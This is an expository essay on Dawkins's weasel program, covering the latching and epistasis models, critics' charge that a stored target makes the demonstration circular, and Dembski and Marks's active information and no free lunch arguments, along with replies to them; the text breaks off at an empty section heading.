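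"There's Plenty of Time for Evolution" considers a string of L letters drawn from an alphabet of K letters. If all L letters have to come right in the same round, the average number of rounds is K^L. If correct letters stay, the average grows only as K log L. The paper's example has 20,000 loci, or letter positions, and an alphabet of 40. Guessing the whole string at once would take 40^20,000 rounds, or about 10^32,041 (the paper prints 10^34,040, an arithmetical error that doesn't affect the argument). With latching, it takes about 390 rounds.

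The small number is less surprising given that 1 in 40 of the unfinished loci becomes correct in each round, leaving 39 in 40. After r rounds, about 20,000 × (39/40)^r are left, and this falls to one at r = 391. The paper's figure of 390 is only the main term of a longer formula, which gives an average of about 414. Doubling the number of loci would add only about 27 rounds, because that is how long it takes to halve the number remaining.

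Wilf and Ewens chose 40 by a rough calculation. A million births a year, each with about five new mutations in working parts of the genome, would supply 5 million mutations, or 250 for each of 20,000 genes. If 1 in 10,000 of these mutations is an improvement, a given gene has a 1 in 40 chance of getting an improvement each year.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, in Why Evolution Is True's *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), was impressed by how much time the model saved, but said that biologists already knew that different genes evolve in parallel. He added that a population sometimes loses a favourable mutation by chance before it can spread. A reader commented that the model locks successful guesses in place and the weasel program doesn't, and estimated that the weasel program's running time would grow as KL log L instead. That is a good estimate for the programs in the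 table that change one letter at a time, and Doerr and colleagues' formula has the same form.

A post with the same title, Freethought Blogs' *There's plenty of time for evolution*, recommends the formula as an answer to the all-at-once calculation but warns against using it to estimate how long anything takes to evolve. The model overstates the power of selection, since in nature a good amino acid only becomes less likely to change. It also requires an exact match, when many slightly different proteins would work. The post says a protein of 300 amino acids would take about 50 guesses. That figure uses base-10 logarithms, and the natural logarithm gives about 114.

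Correct letters in such a model can't change very often, either. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, studies a single string in which wrong letters are redrawn with probability μ and correct ones with a smaller probability ν. With no competing copies, only this lower rate of change protects a correct letter. In the long run, each letter is right a fraction μ/(μ + ν(N − 1)) of the time, where N is the number of possible characters. Arthur reasons that a phrase of length L will turn up in a reasonable time only if this fraction is at least 1 − 1/L, so ν can't exceed μ/((N − 1)(L − 1)).

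For the weasel phrase, the limit on the mutation rate for right letters is 1/702 of the rate for wrong letters. The weasel program exceeds this limit by a factor of 702 because it mutates right and wrong letters at the same rate. It still succeeds because selection among many copies preserves right letters, as a latch would. Wilf and Ewens use a latch to represent selection, which is reasonable as long as selection in the population is strong enough to keep each improvement.

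### When letters don't count separately

In *Time and Information in Evolution*, Ewert, Dembski and colleagues (2012) replied to Wilf and Ewens on behalf of intelligent design. Some of their objections concern the model's values. Wilf and Ewens never say how long a round lasts, and in humans even a strongly beneficial mutation has at most about a 1% chance of spreading through the whole population. This is a fair correction, and Wilf and Ewens had themselves written that only some favourable mutations become established, but it barely weakens their argument. If only 1 improvement in 100 survives, the effective value of K rises from 40 to 4,000 and the number of rounds rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 42,000, which is still far below 10^32,041.

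Their main and more serious objection is that the model assumes each improvement is useful whether or not the others are present. To illustrate this, they alternate letters from "all the world is a stage" and the weasel line. The result is gibberish, yet a weasel-style score would put it halfway between two good sentences. Genes often depend on one another too. Ewert and colleagues cite biotin, a vitamin whose manufacture takes four dedicated genes, and note that two mutations that are each helpful alone can be harmful together. Biologists call such interactions epistasis.

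To measure how much the assumption matters, they change the model to give credit only for complete words. A word of W letters then acts like one letter from an alphabet of K^W symbols, and there are L/W words to find, so the time grows as K^W log(L/W). The 390 rounds become about 14,700 with two-letter words and about 22 million with four-letter words.

In the formula, the length of the phrase appears only inside the logarithm, so a long phrase made of short words is still easy to find. The search time grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece that gets no credit until it is complete. If the weasel program gave credit only for whole words and redrew the unfinished ones, METHINKS alone would take an average of 282 billion tries. At the 400 strings a second estimated earlier for Dawkins's computer, that would take about 22 years, far too long for a demonstration but far less than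 the 10^30 years he gave for the whole line.

Ewert and colleagues say that their word model isn't meant to be realistic and only tests the effect of the assumption. It does that well, but it can't show how large the all-or-nothing pieces in real genomes are, so they turn to laboratory evidence for that. They cite work, co-written by one of them, which concluded that converting one enzyme to the function of another would take at least seven coordinated mutations, and they put the odds of getting seven specific changes at 1 in 10^22. Those odds apply only if none of the seven is useful without the rest and no other route leads to the new function. They also cite experiments in which beneficial mutations help less when others are already present. This dependence is much milder, because each mutation still helps and selection can accumulate them one at a time.

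Arthur considers another kind of dependence, in which the letters have to become correct in a fixed order. He illustrates it with a word puzzle, turning HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If any string is allowed, four changes are enough: HEAD, TEAD, TAAD, TAID, TAIL. If every step has to be an English word, one possible route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, which takes five. The change from TEAL to TELL replaces one wrong letter with another, so it wouldn't raise the score in the weasel program. For some pairs of words, there may be no route.

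If there is exactly one workable order, each letter has to wait for the one before it, and the average time for an alphabet of K letters is KL − (L − 1) rounds when every wrong letter is redrawn each time. That makes 729 rounds for the weasel phrase instead of 104. With the numbers used by Wilf and Ewens, the different assumptions give:

| What earns credit | How the time grows | Rounds for 20,000 loci and 40 letters |
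|---|---|---|
| Any correct letter | K log L | about 390 |
| Complete two-letter words | K^2 log(L/2) | about 14,700 |
| Correct letters, in one fixed order | KL | about 780,000 |
| Complete four-letter words | K^4 log(L/4) | about 22 million |
| Only the complete string | K^L | about 10^32,041 |

Letters can therefore depend on one another without making the search hopeless. The fixed order is strict, because only one letter can make progress at a time, but each step is still small and is rewarded separately. Wilf and Ewens's model shows that the last row is the wrong calculation for a process that keeps partial successes. It assumes, but doesn't show, that biology belongs in the first row. The word model of Ewert and colleagues shows that the answer depends heavily on this assumption, but it gives no reason to put biology in the last row either.

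A bigger population can't make up for a lack of partial credit. Arthur calculates that a billion random tries with a 26-letter alphabet can be expected to find a string of about 6 letters. If a billion individuals each make a billion tries, the length only doubles, to about 12.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke argues that mathematical models can produce almost any search time, from logarithmic to exponential or worse, depending on how fitness varies between genomes, and that which model applies to living things is an empirical question. A perfectly smooth landscape with one peak gives the quick result of Wilf and Ewens, while a peak surrounded by a wide flat plain takes exponentially long to find, because the plain has no fitness differences to guide the search. Epistasis, in which the effect of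 one mutation depends on others, doesn't always slow evolution. Wilke and his co-authors ran simulations in which certain kinds of epistasis made evolution faster, with harmful mutations serving as stepping stones to useful combinations.

As evidence from nature, he cites a new ability that arose in a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli*, and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. These examples show that evolution can find some new functions in the time available, but biologists still have to investigate whether each complex organ had a similarly easy route.

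## Does a fixed target make the demonstration circular?

The weasel program rewards each correct letter by comparing every copy with the finished sentence. Critics say this makes the demonstration circular, because it assumes what it sets out to show. Whether they are right depends on which claim the program is used to support. It can show without circularity that a search that builds on partial successes is far faster than one that starts afresh each time, because both searches have the same target sentence. But it is no evidence that natural selection can come up with new adaptations, because Dawkins typed in the result beforehand.

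Some critics treat the program as a demonstration of evolution as a whole. Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Weasel Program vs the Information Life Acquires En Route* (2022) describes it as showing that Darwinian evolution can produce the sentence in a short time. But TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1* (2003), replying to an older version of the objection, says that Dawkins offered the program only as a demonstration of selection.

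### Three objections in one

Critics tend to combine three complaints that have different answers. Salvo's *The Weasel Program* makes all three in one sentence when it objects that an intelligent designer programmed the simulation to aim for a particular distant goal.

Some critics object that evolution, unlike the program, has no distant goal. David Berlinski, a writer on mathematics who doubts Darwin's theory, made this objection in "The Deniable Darwin", a 1996 essay in *Commentary*. He imagines a Head Monkey who compares the typing monkeys' work with the phrase and saves the letters that match. If evolution is blind, he asks, how does it represent the target, and who measures the distance to it? The intelligent design advocate Stephen Meyer wrote in 2004 that such programs select for closeness to a future function instead of for a present one (quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Target?*,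 2006). Benjamin Wiker and Jonathan Witt, whose 2006 book is discussed in First Things' *Monkeys and Typewriters*, object that the computer "knows precisely where it's headed". Dawkins had already made this point in his caveat about the program, as Salvo acknowledges.

Critics also complain that the program contains the answer before it runs. The Panda's Thumb quotes Royal Truman, of the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis, as saying that "the outcome is rigged" and that the process cannot fail to reach its target. It also quotes Dembski, who accuses Dawkins of "stacking the deck" and asks what the program could arrive at except the phrase it started with.

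The third complaint is that the programmer, an intelligent being, chose the target sentence. Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland raised this objection in 1998, and *Time's up for the comatose watchmaker*, in Times Higher Education, accuses Dawkins of "smuggling an intelligent designer into his illustrations". Sober attributes a similar misunderstanding to the biochemist Michael Behe's 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*.

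A program can be open to one of these complaints but not another. Dawkins's biomorph program stores no target picture, but a person chooses which forms reproduce. A program that checks each string against the *Hamlet* line and reports only "yes" or "no" stores the answer but doesn't use it to guide the search.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the complaints make an argument against Darwin's theory as well as against the program:

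1. The program contains the target phrase before the run begins.
2. In each generation, it keeps the copy that most resembles that phrase.
3. Therefore it succeeds only because someone gave it the answer.
4. Nature has no stored answer and no distant goal.
5. Therefore the program doesn't show where adaptations come from.
6. Therefore natural selection can't build adaptations without a designer.

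Not every critic reaches step 6. Berlinski says that he is not defending creationism and that the rational alternative to Darwin's theory is "intelligent uncertainty".

Steps 1 and 2 describe the program correctly. Step 3 is true if "only because" means that the program wouldn't have found the phrase without having it in memory, but false if it means that having the phrase in memory is enough to explain the success.

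Truman's remark that the process cannot fail suggests the second meaning. But in practice the program can fail. If the mutation rate is too high, it stalls well short of the phrase, even though the phrase is stored in memory throughout.

Dembski says more carefully that the program converges on the target with probability 1. That is true if the run has no time limit, because at any mutation rate above zero each copy has a tiny chance of matching the whole phrase. But random typing with no time limit also produces the phrase with probability 1, and the two programs differ in how long they take.

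### The control

Dawkins's single-step program serves as a control, like a sugar pill in a drug trial. It compares its strings with METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, just as the cumulative program does, but it fails. The cumulative program's speed must therefore come from something the single-step program lacks.

The programs can differ in whether they give a string credit for each correct letter or only for the complete phrase, and in whether they copy new strings from the last winner or generate them from scratch. All four combinations store the phrase in memory. The table shows roughly how many strings each has to test.

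| | Strings copied from the last winner | Strings typed from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct letter | A few thousand | 10^40 |
| Credit for the complete phrase only | 10^40 | 10^40 |

The top right combination is the weasel program with its mutation rate set to 1. The program still picks the best string from each batch of 100. That string usually has four or five letters right, but the next batch inherits none of them.

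In the bottom left combination, the program copies the winner faithfully but treats a string with 27 correct letters the same as one with none. All the wrong copies tie, so the computer chooses among them at random and the string wanders. The chance of success within a given number of strings is no better than with random typing.

The stored phrase is therefore not enough to make the search quick. The program must also give partial credit for each correct letter, and the copies must inherit the letters that earned it. The phrase determines where the search ends. If Dawkins had typed in a different line of the same length, the program would have reached it just as fast.

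### The critics' best answer

Defenders of the objection can accept all this. *Weasel Ware*, from Dembski and Marks's lab, includes the control as a "needle in a haystack" oracle that answers only yes or no. The lab calculates that a random search using this oracle needs a median of 8.3 × 10^39 queries. So these critics agree that a program can contain the target phrase and get almost no help from it.

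They answer that the help comes from the partial credit, which a programmer has to supply. Each report that a string has, say, 11 letters right is a hint about the phrase, and the search receives thousands of these hints. On this view, the single-step program fails because it gets no useful hints, and the comparison shows only that hints are valuable. *Weasel Ware* concludes that the help comes from the oracle, not the evolutionary algorithm.

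The lab backs this up by changing the score. Its software can rank strings by a property unrelated to the *Hamlet* line, such as the number of vowels. Copying, mutation and selection continue, but the search for the line gets much worse because only 10 of its 28 characters are vowels. A string of only vowels can therefore match the line in at most 10 places.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that copying, mutation and selection will find a particular sentence whatever the scoring rule. But the vowel search does find vowels. It looks like a failure only because the lab still measures it against a sentence it isn't selecting for. Critics and defenders of the program can agree that selection increases whatever the score rewards.

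The claim that the help comes from the oracle and not from the algorithm is harder to accept, because in the table partial credit without inheritance is as useless as inheritance without partial credit. Neither alone explains the result. The lab is right that cleverer methods get more out of the same hints than copying with errors does, but those methods also have to carry information from one query to the next.

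The remaining claim in step 3, that someone had to supply the scoring rule, is plainly true of the program. Whether this matters for evolution depends on whether anything in nature favors partial solutions without a programmer.

### What takes the place of the score

Most people in this dispute accept step 4. Dembski himself has described natural selection as working without plans or purposes. Berlinski is less sure, because he sees long-term trends in the history of life, especially towards more complex nervous systems. But a trend doesn't require a target, since it can result from many separate steps that were each advantageous at the time.

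Berlinski also gives the clearest account of what is wrong with the program's kind of selection. His example, in a reply printed with a letter from the evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr, is a textbook version of the program with the target BASIC BIOLOGICAL MODELING IS FUN. If a string of gibberish begins with B, the computer scores it higher because the finished sentence will begin with B. The computer is using information that a living thing could not have. Berlinski says that rewarding the B breaks a "rule against deferred success", under which a Darwinian process can keep something only for what it does now.

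He is right that the B has no present use as English. But his description wrongly suggests that the program selects letters for their future benefit. A copy wins because its score is higher now, and the program never accepts a lower score for the sake of a higher one later. If someone replaced the target phrase halfway through a run, the program would start moving towards the new one in the next generation, and the letters that matched only the old one would be lost. The program rewards copies at the right time but for an unrealistic reason, their resemblance to a sentence that nothing in the program can read.

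Sober, replying to Behe, agrees that a person chooses the message on his imaginary combination lock. But he denies that a designer must also choose the features of living things for the lock to illustrate evolution. The lock is only meant to distinguish random variation from selective retention. In nature, organisms keep a trait because it helps them survive and reproduce, and a trait can be helpful without a designer. Thick fur, for example, keeps an animal warm in a cold climate whether or not anyone intended it to.

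This answers the complaint about the programmer but not the separate complaint that half-finished organs are useless, which is central to Behe's wider case against Darwinism.

In nature, reproductive success therefore takes the place of the score. Sober defines an organism's fitness as its ability to survive and reproduce, expressed as a probability. The weasel program calculates a score and then uses it to select which copy will breed. In nature, some organisms leave more offspring than others without anyone calculating a score first, though a biologist may estimate their fitness afterwards. In Natural History (2005), Dawkins describes Darwin's idea as the nonrandom survival of randomly varying hereditary instructions.

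Orr answers Berlinski with the example of a worm. If a worm with a patch of light-sensitive tissue leaves a few more offspring than a worm that can't tell light from dark, patches become common. If a later worm with a rough lens over its patch escapes a few more predators, lenses become common too. Orr says the only guide is "sheer, cold demographics". Neither step involves a comparison with a finished eye.

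A feature's present advantage can differ from its resemblance to the final form. One worm might have a light-sensitive patch and no lens, while another has a clear lens over skin that can't detect light. A weasel-style score would rank them equally, because each has one of the two parts. But only the first worm can detect a passing shadow. Natural selection would favour the patch but not the lens, and would even act against the lens if growing it used resources the worm needed.

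People have observed antibiotic resistance, another of Orr's examples. The drug works as a harsh scoring rule because it kills the bacteria that can't tolerate it, while those that can multiply. But it contains no description of a resistant bacterium. An intelligent being, the doctor, did supply the test by choosing to use the drug, but the doctor hoped no bacteria would survive it, and nobody chose the mutations that let some survive.

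If selection compared organisms with an ideal design, it should leave fewer clumsy results. Sober points out that the human spine is badly suited to walking upright and makes more sense as a modified version of a four-legged animal's spine. The panda has a paw much like that of meat-eating bears, and it strips bamboo with a spur of wrist bone that an engineer could easily have improved. He uses these cases as evidence against a benevolent designer, but they also fit a process that preserves small improvements to what the ancestors already had. Such a process favors the best of the available variants, which may still be far from ideal.

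The weasel program also accepts only one answer, whereas a biological problem can have many. Karl Wessel, in a letter published alongside Orr's, describes a 1986 experiment on the bacterium *E. coli* by Marshall Horwitz and Lawrence Loeb. They replaced a 19-letter stretch of DNA in a promoter, the region that switches a gene on, with random sequences. They then tested whether the bacteria could still resist the antibiotic tetracycline, regardless of how closely the new DNA matched the old. Many of the random sequences worked as well as the original or better, and some of the best looked nothing like it.

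Berlinski replies that promoters are undemanding, because only a few of their letters matter, and that most of the random sequences failed. He quotes the experimenters' very rough estimate that 2 per cent of about 3 × 10^11 possible sequences would work. But on that estimate about 6 billion sequences would work, and one random try in 50 would find one. His caution is reasonable for proteins, which may be much harder to get right. The experiment still shows that a piece of DNA can do a job without resembling the piece it replaced.

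### From a poor model to an impossible process

Step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4 and doesn't need step 3. Because the program selects by resemblance to a stored phrase and nature doesn't, running it can't show where adaptations come from. Dawkins grants this. Dembski also fairly asks what else the program could arrive at. It can't arrive at anything else, so anyone who cites it as evidence that selection creates novelty is making a mistake.

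Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5, because a bad illustration of a process isn't evidence that the process doesn't happen. A globe turned by a motor misrepresents why the Earth turns, but that gives us no reason to doubt that the Earth turns. The programmer's involvement is also a weak objection. People write every simulation, including simulations of things that happen without people, and a simulation of evolution has to include some rule for fitness, as TalkOrigins Archive points out.

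To reach step 6, a critic would have to show that the intermediate stages of complex organs brought no advantage when they appeared, that no natural process other than selection could have produced those organs, and that a designer did. The weasel program can't support any of these premises, because it has no organs and no environment.

Times Higher Education says that a succession of millions of small miracles is no less unlikely than one colossal miracle. This would be right if all the small miracles had to happen together, because their probabilities would then multiply. But if each success is kept, the waiting times add instead, which is why Hardison's letter-by-letter program needs only a few hundred draws. Improvements may not accumulate so easily in biology. That depends on whether each one is useful enough to keep, which the comparison to miracles doesn't address.

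Salvo addresses that question more directly when it says that natural selection tends to eliminate dysfunctional offspring. This is true, and the program's half-finished phrases are dysfunctional as sentences, but the objection applies to evolution only if the real intermediates were dysfunctional too. The worm with a light-sensitive patch could do something its parents could not, so it was not a broken version of an animal with a lens.

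Berlinski turns the same doubt into a dilemma in his reply to Orr. If evolution can keep only changes that are favourable when they arise, he sees no reason to think it could produce any elaborate structure. If it can also keep neutral changes that will be favourable later, he sees no reason to call it Darwinian.

The second half of the dilemma leaves out chance. As Sober explains, a gene variant that makes no difference to fitness can still become more or less common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. A neutral variant can therefore persist for a while and turn out to be useful when conditions change, even though nothing preserved it for that purpose. Berlinski could fairly say that selection didn't preserve the variant, but drift, like selection, requires no foresight.

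The first half of the dilemma is close to the premise that step 6 needs, but Berlinski states it as a doubt and doesn't argue for it. Elsewhere in the same exchange, he says it is premature to ask whether selection could have produced an eye until biologists know how the visual system works. He compares this to asking whether someone who starts at one and keeps adding two will reach an unspecified number. Nobody can say, although we know the person will never reach 18. If he is right, it is also too early to conclude that selection could not have produced an eye.

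## Can the information supplied by the target be measured?

Dembski and Marks have tried to quantify the complaint that the weasel program contains its own answer. They compare a search's chance of success with that of blind guessing, and call the improvement active information. This is easy to calculate for the weasel program, because the target and the number of possible strings are known. Using it against evolution also requires deciding what blind guessing would mean in nature and how likely a helpful search was to exist. Critics mostly accept Dembski and Marks's theorems but dispute those two decisions.

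### From a lock to the phrase

Dembski and Marks start with p, the probability that a blind search succeeds, and q, the probability that the search under study succeeds. They then define:

- endogenous information, −log2 p, which measures how hard the problem is for a blind search
- exogenous information, −log2 q, which measures how hard it still is for the search under study
- active information, log2(q/p), which is the difference between the two

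The unit is the bit, and each bit of active information doubles the chance of success.

Their example is a lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9. A thief who tries eight of the 100,000 combinations has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, which is 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the thief learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain. Eight tries then have an 8 in 3,125 chance, or 8.6 bits. The tip supplies 5 bits, one for each wheel, because it halves the possibilities for each digit. A false tip has negative active information. If the digits were all odd, a thief who tried only even ones would never open the lock.

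A single random string matches the weasel phrase with probability 1/27^28, so the endogenous information is 28 × log2 27, or about 133 bits. A search certain to find the phrase has q = 1, so its active information is the full 133 bits.

Some of those bits come from making many guesses. Dembski and Marks calculate that Q random guesses provide about log2 Q bits. The program that makes 100 copies and changes one letter in each tests 4,760 strings on average, and testing that many random strings would provide 12 bits. So only about 120 of the 133 bits come from the program's use of its scores. Dembski and Marks count the other 12 as active information too, although making more guesses requires no knowledge of the target.

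The figure also depends on what counts as a blind search. The 133 bits are for a typist who hits all 27 keys equally often. Dembski and Marks calculate that typing each letter as often as it occurs in English reduces this by 0.709 bits per character, or about 20 bits over 28 characters of typical English, leaving about 113 bits for a line of this length. They say other baselines are possible, but the uniform one is their default, and much of the later argument concerns that choice.

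### Three oracles

The weasel program gets information about the target phrase only through the answers to its queries. *Weasel Ware* compares three oracles that contain the same phrase but give different kinds of answer.

A yes-or-no answer to whether a string matches the whole target supplies at most one bit on average, reaching one bit only when yes and no are equally likely. A random string has a 1 in 1.2 × 10^40 chance of matching, so the average answer supplies about 10^-38 bits, which is why random typing is so slow.

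The Hamming oracle, which the weasel program uses, counts the errors. There are 29 possible answers, from 0 to 28, so an answer can carry at most log2 29, or 4.9 bits. No method can therefore guarantee finding the phrase in fewer than 28 queries. Most answers carry much less than the maximum. A random string nearly always has three or fewer letters right, so the answer to the first query carries only about 1.9 bits on average.

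The third oracle lists the correct letters. It has 2^28 possible answers, so in principle an answer could carry 28 bits. For a random string, the answer gives only about 6.4 bits on average, because most of the letters are wrong and learning that a letter is wrong rules out only one of 27 symbols.

That list allows a much quicker method than partitioned search. The searcher submits 28 As, and the oracle marks every place where the phrase has an A. The searcher then submits 28 Bs, and so on through the alphabet. After 26 queries, any unfilled position must hold the 27th symbol, so 26 queries always suffice. *Weasel Ware* points out that the length of the text makes no difference, and that 27 queries would recover every book in the Library of Congress. But each query and each answer would have to be as long as the whole library. Counting queries is fair for comparing methods that use the same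 oracle, but it can be misleading when the answers differ so much in size.

### A better way to use the error count

Ewert and colleagues designed a two-stage method, called the frequency of occurrence Hamming oracle algorithm (FOOHOA), that extracts more information from the error count than an evolutionary search does.

The algorithm begins by submitting strings that each repeat a single symbol. If the target is the weasel phrase, a string of 28 Es has 24 errors, so the phrase contains four Es. After at most 26 such queries, the algorithm has the number of times each symbol occurs, but not where. For this phrase, the counts supply about 58 of the 133 bits. The other 75 bits are in the order of the symbols, since about 4.6 × 10^22 arrangements are still possible. The list oracle would have revealed the entire phrase from the same 26 strings.

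The algorithm then works through the positions from left to right, testing two symbols at once. The phrase has five spaces, so a string of 28 spaces has 23 errors. Replacing the first space with an E would raise the count to 24 if the phrase began with a space, or lower it to 22 if it began with an E. The phrase begins with an M, so the count stays at 23, and the algorithm can rule out both symbols for that position. It tries the most common remaining symbols first and updates its counts whenever it places one.

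Ewert and colleagues find that this yields roughly one bit per query. At that rate, finding the weasel phrase would take about 130 queries, and probably fewer because it uses only 12 of the 27 symbols. The table compares this rate with those of the methods already described, calculated as 133 bits divided by the number of queries.

| What the oracle reports | Method | Queries | Bits per query |
|---|---|---|---|
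| Yes or no | Random typing | 1.2 × 10^40 | 10^-38 |
| Number of errors | 100 copies, one letter changed in each | 4,760 | 0.03 |
| Number of errors | One copy at a time, worse copies rejected | 2,969 | 0.04 |
| Number of errors | FOOHOA | about 130 or fewer | about 1 |
| Correct letters | Partitioned search | 104 | 1.3 |
| Correct letters | One symbol at a time | 26 | 5.1 |

Even FOOHOA may not be the best method. For very short strings, Ewert and colleagues used a computer to examine every possible search procedure. With six binary digits, the best procedure needs 3.875 queries on average, or about 1.5 bits per query. The calculation grows so fast with string length that they could not do it for anything near the length of the weasel phrase.

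FOOHOA beats evolutionary search because it records every earlier answer and submits some strings only to learn from them. A string of 28 Es has only four letters right, so the weasel program would discard it in favour of the best string from almost any later generation. Living things can't search as FOOHOA does either, since an organism has to survive to pass anything on. The comparison shows that a designer who kept a record of past answers could solve the puzzle faster than selection does, but it doesn't count against selection as an explanation of how organisms came to be as they are.

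### No free lunch

Active information measures the help that a search receives. Dembski has relied on the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, to argue that this help must come from a designer. Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains what the theorem covers in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005).

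The theorem applies to search algorithms that submit candidates from a finite set one at a time, never repeat a candidate, and may use all the earlier scores to choose the next. Each candidate has one of a finite set of possible scores. Averaged over every way of assigning scores to candidates, with equal weight, all such algorithms have the same chance of finding a target within any given number of queries, so none does better than blind sampling.

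Häggström's short proof starts from the fact that picking one of the assignments at random, with all equally likely, is the same as rolling a fair die separately for each candidate to decide its score. The scores already seen therefore don't help predict the rest, so it doesn't matter which candidate is checked next. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

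The theorem depends on averaging over all assignments of scores to strings, and almost all of these are completely disordered. In a typical one, a string with 27 letters of the weasel phrase right would be no better a starting point than gibberish. If we average only over scoring rules that count matches with some phrase, the theorem no longer applies. The weasel program works equally well with any of those rules, because it only needs scores that rise as the string gets closer to the phrase.

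Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch* applies the theorem to evolution. As Häggström reconstructs the argument, if the fitness of different DNA sequences is as disordered as the theorem assumes, natural selection can't work, and if it isn't, a designer must have arranged it.

Häggström rejects both halves. If fitness were that disordered, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome at random, and given the human mutation rate we would all be dead. But most such changes have no detectable effect. Similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which he calls clustering, and this allows a step-by-step search to make progress. Clustering also has ordinary explanations. For example, much of human DNA doesn't code for anything, and similar causes often have similar effects.

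Wolpert himself dismissed Dembski's book in a 2002 review whose title describes its treatment of the theorems as "written in jello". Not all the early objections were sound. Häggström traces to Wolpert the claim that the theorem doesn't cover species that evolve together, and disagrees because the theorem is easy to extend to that case. Like the original, the extended version is irrelevant to biology because it averages over disordered fitness landscapes.

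### The search for a search

Clustering explains why selection can work, but Dembski asks how a search that suits its problem came to exist. He posted an early version of this argument in 2005, and Wolpert and Tom English commented on it in an internet forum, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski "Displaces Darwinism" mathematically* (2005). *The Conservation of Information* (Dembski, 2006) then argued that a "search for a search" is no easier than the original search. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) contains the published proof.

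They illustrate their approach with a grid of 16 squares, one of which is the target. A blind search has a 1 in 16 chance of picking it, which corresponds to 4 bits of information. They represent any other search by a list of 16 probabilities, one for each square, that add up to 1. A search for a search then means drawing one of these lists uniformly at random from all the possible ones.

On average, a list gives the target a probability of 1 in 16, because the draw treats all the squares alike. No more than one list in eight can give the target a probability of one half or better, or the average would be above 1 in 16. The chance of finding a search eight times better than blind guessing is therefore at most 1 in 8. The basic form of the claim that information is conserved is that finding this search takes at least as many bits as the 3 it gains.

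Dembski and Marks prove that the information needed to find such a list can be much greater than this. With K squares and a single target, the fraction of lists that give the target a probability of at least q is (1 − q)^(K − 1). For the grid and a probability of one half, that is (1/2)^15, or 1 in 32,768, so it takes 15 bits to find a list that provides a gain of 3 bits. When q is small, the information needed grows exponentially with the active information gained.

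For the weasel phrase, there are about 1.2 × 10^40 possible strings in place of the 16 squares, so by the same formula, finding a search with an even chance of success would take about 1.2 × 10^40 bits. Yet a weasel program fits on a page, which is at most a few tens of thousands of bits. The first figure is so large because nearly all the lists in the collection consist of about 10^40 unrelated numbers, which no program of reasonable length could produce. It applies to drawing a search from that collection, and Dawkins didn't find his program that way.

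The weaker limit fits the program better. A search certain to find one particular phrase should require at least 133 bits of information, which Dawkins supplied when he typed in the phrase.

To carry the result over to evolution, one has to accept several assumptions about how searches arise:

- A list of final probabilities is an adequate description of a search, whether or not the process copies anything or responds to fitness.
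- Every such list is possible, including those that avoid the target.
- Nature's search is like a random draw from this collection, with no list favoured.
- The draw has no connection with the target.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. In nature, the cold climate that makes thick fur useful also makes furry animals leave more offspring, so no separate process is needed to find a search that matches the target.

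### Is the uniform baseline neutral?

Both theorems start from the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Dembski and Marks defend this with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, an early eighteenth-century rule that every possibility should be given the same probability when there is no prior knowledge. They devoted another 2009 paper to the principle, which they call a foundation of conservation of information.

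A uniform distribution is reasonable for the lock, since its owner could have chosen any combination and the thief has no idea which. But Häggström says that uniform distributions have no privileged status as descriptions of nature and seldom fit physical or biological systems. When Dembski and Marks answered his paper, he replied with an essay titled "Uniform distribution is a model assumption", according to The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007).

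Häggström shows that a uniform distribution over fitness functions is a very strong assumption, although it may look open-minded because it includes every possible pattern. Suppose biologists measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring DNA sequences, with each pair far from the others, and find that fitness is nearly the same within each pair but varies widely between pairs. Any scientist would take this as strong evidence that neighbours generally have similar fitness. On the uniform assumption, however, the measurements have no bearing on the next pair, because each sequence's fitness is independent of every other's. Someone who started from that assumption could never learn from any amount of evidence that fitness has a structure.

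*How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* compares this to a picture with random pixels. Treating all possible pictures as equally likely means being nearly certain that the picture will look plain grey, even though the assumption sounds neutral.

The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse makes a related objection in *A reply to Dembski's review of my book* (The Panda's Thumb, 2022). He argues that a probability argument needs a good grasp of the possible outcomes and a suitable distribution over them, and that biologists have neither for complex adaptations. Dembski's review (2022) had said that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information" and so can't ultimately explain that information. Measuring how much information selection siphons off requires a baseline, and Rosenhouse's point is that nobody knows the right one.

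### Is it information?

In *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Erik Tellgren objects to the vocabulary. He points out that Dembski and Marks have taken the logarithms of two probabilities and of their ratio and renamed all three "information".

Taking logarithms is harmless in itself. Dembski and Marks compare their measure to decibels, and bits are convenient because they add up. The name "active information" is more of a problem, because it suggests that someone put knowledge into the search. The measure shows only how far the odds have shifted, whatever the cause. A loaded die that lands on six half the time has about 1.6 bits of active information for sixes, whether a cheat weighted it or the factory made it badly.

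The logarithm can also change a conclusion. *The Search for a Search* includes a theorem that any departure from blind search has, on average, negative active information. Dembski and Marks infer that unfounded assumptions make a search worse than blind guessing. But a search can have negative active information on average and still succeed as often as blind guessing. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Someone who opens the left box three times out of four finds it half the time, as does someone who tosses a coin. The average active information is nevertheless about −0.2 bits, because the chance of success is half as large again when the prize is in the left box, which adds about 0.6 bits, and is halved when the prize is in the right box, which subtracts 1 bit.

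### Where natural selection gets its information

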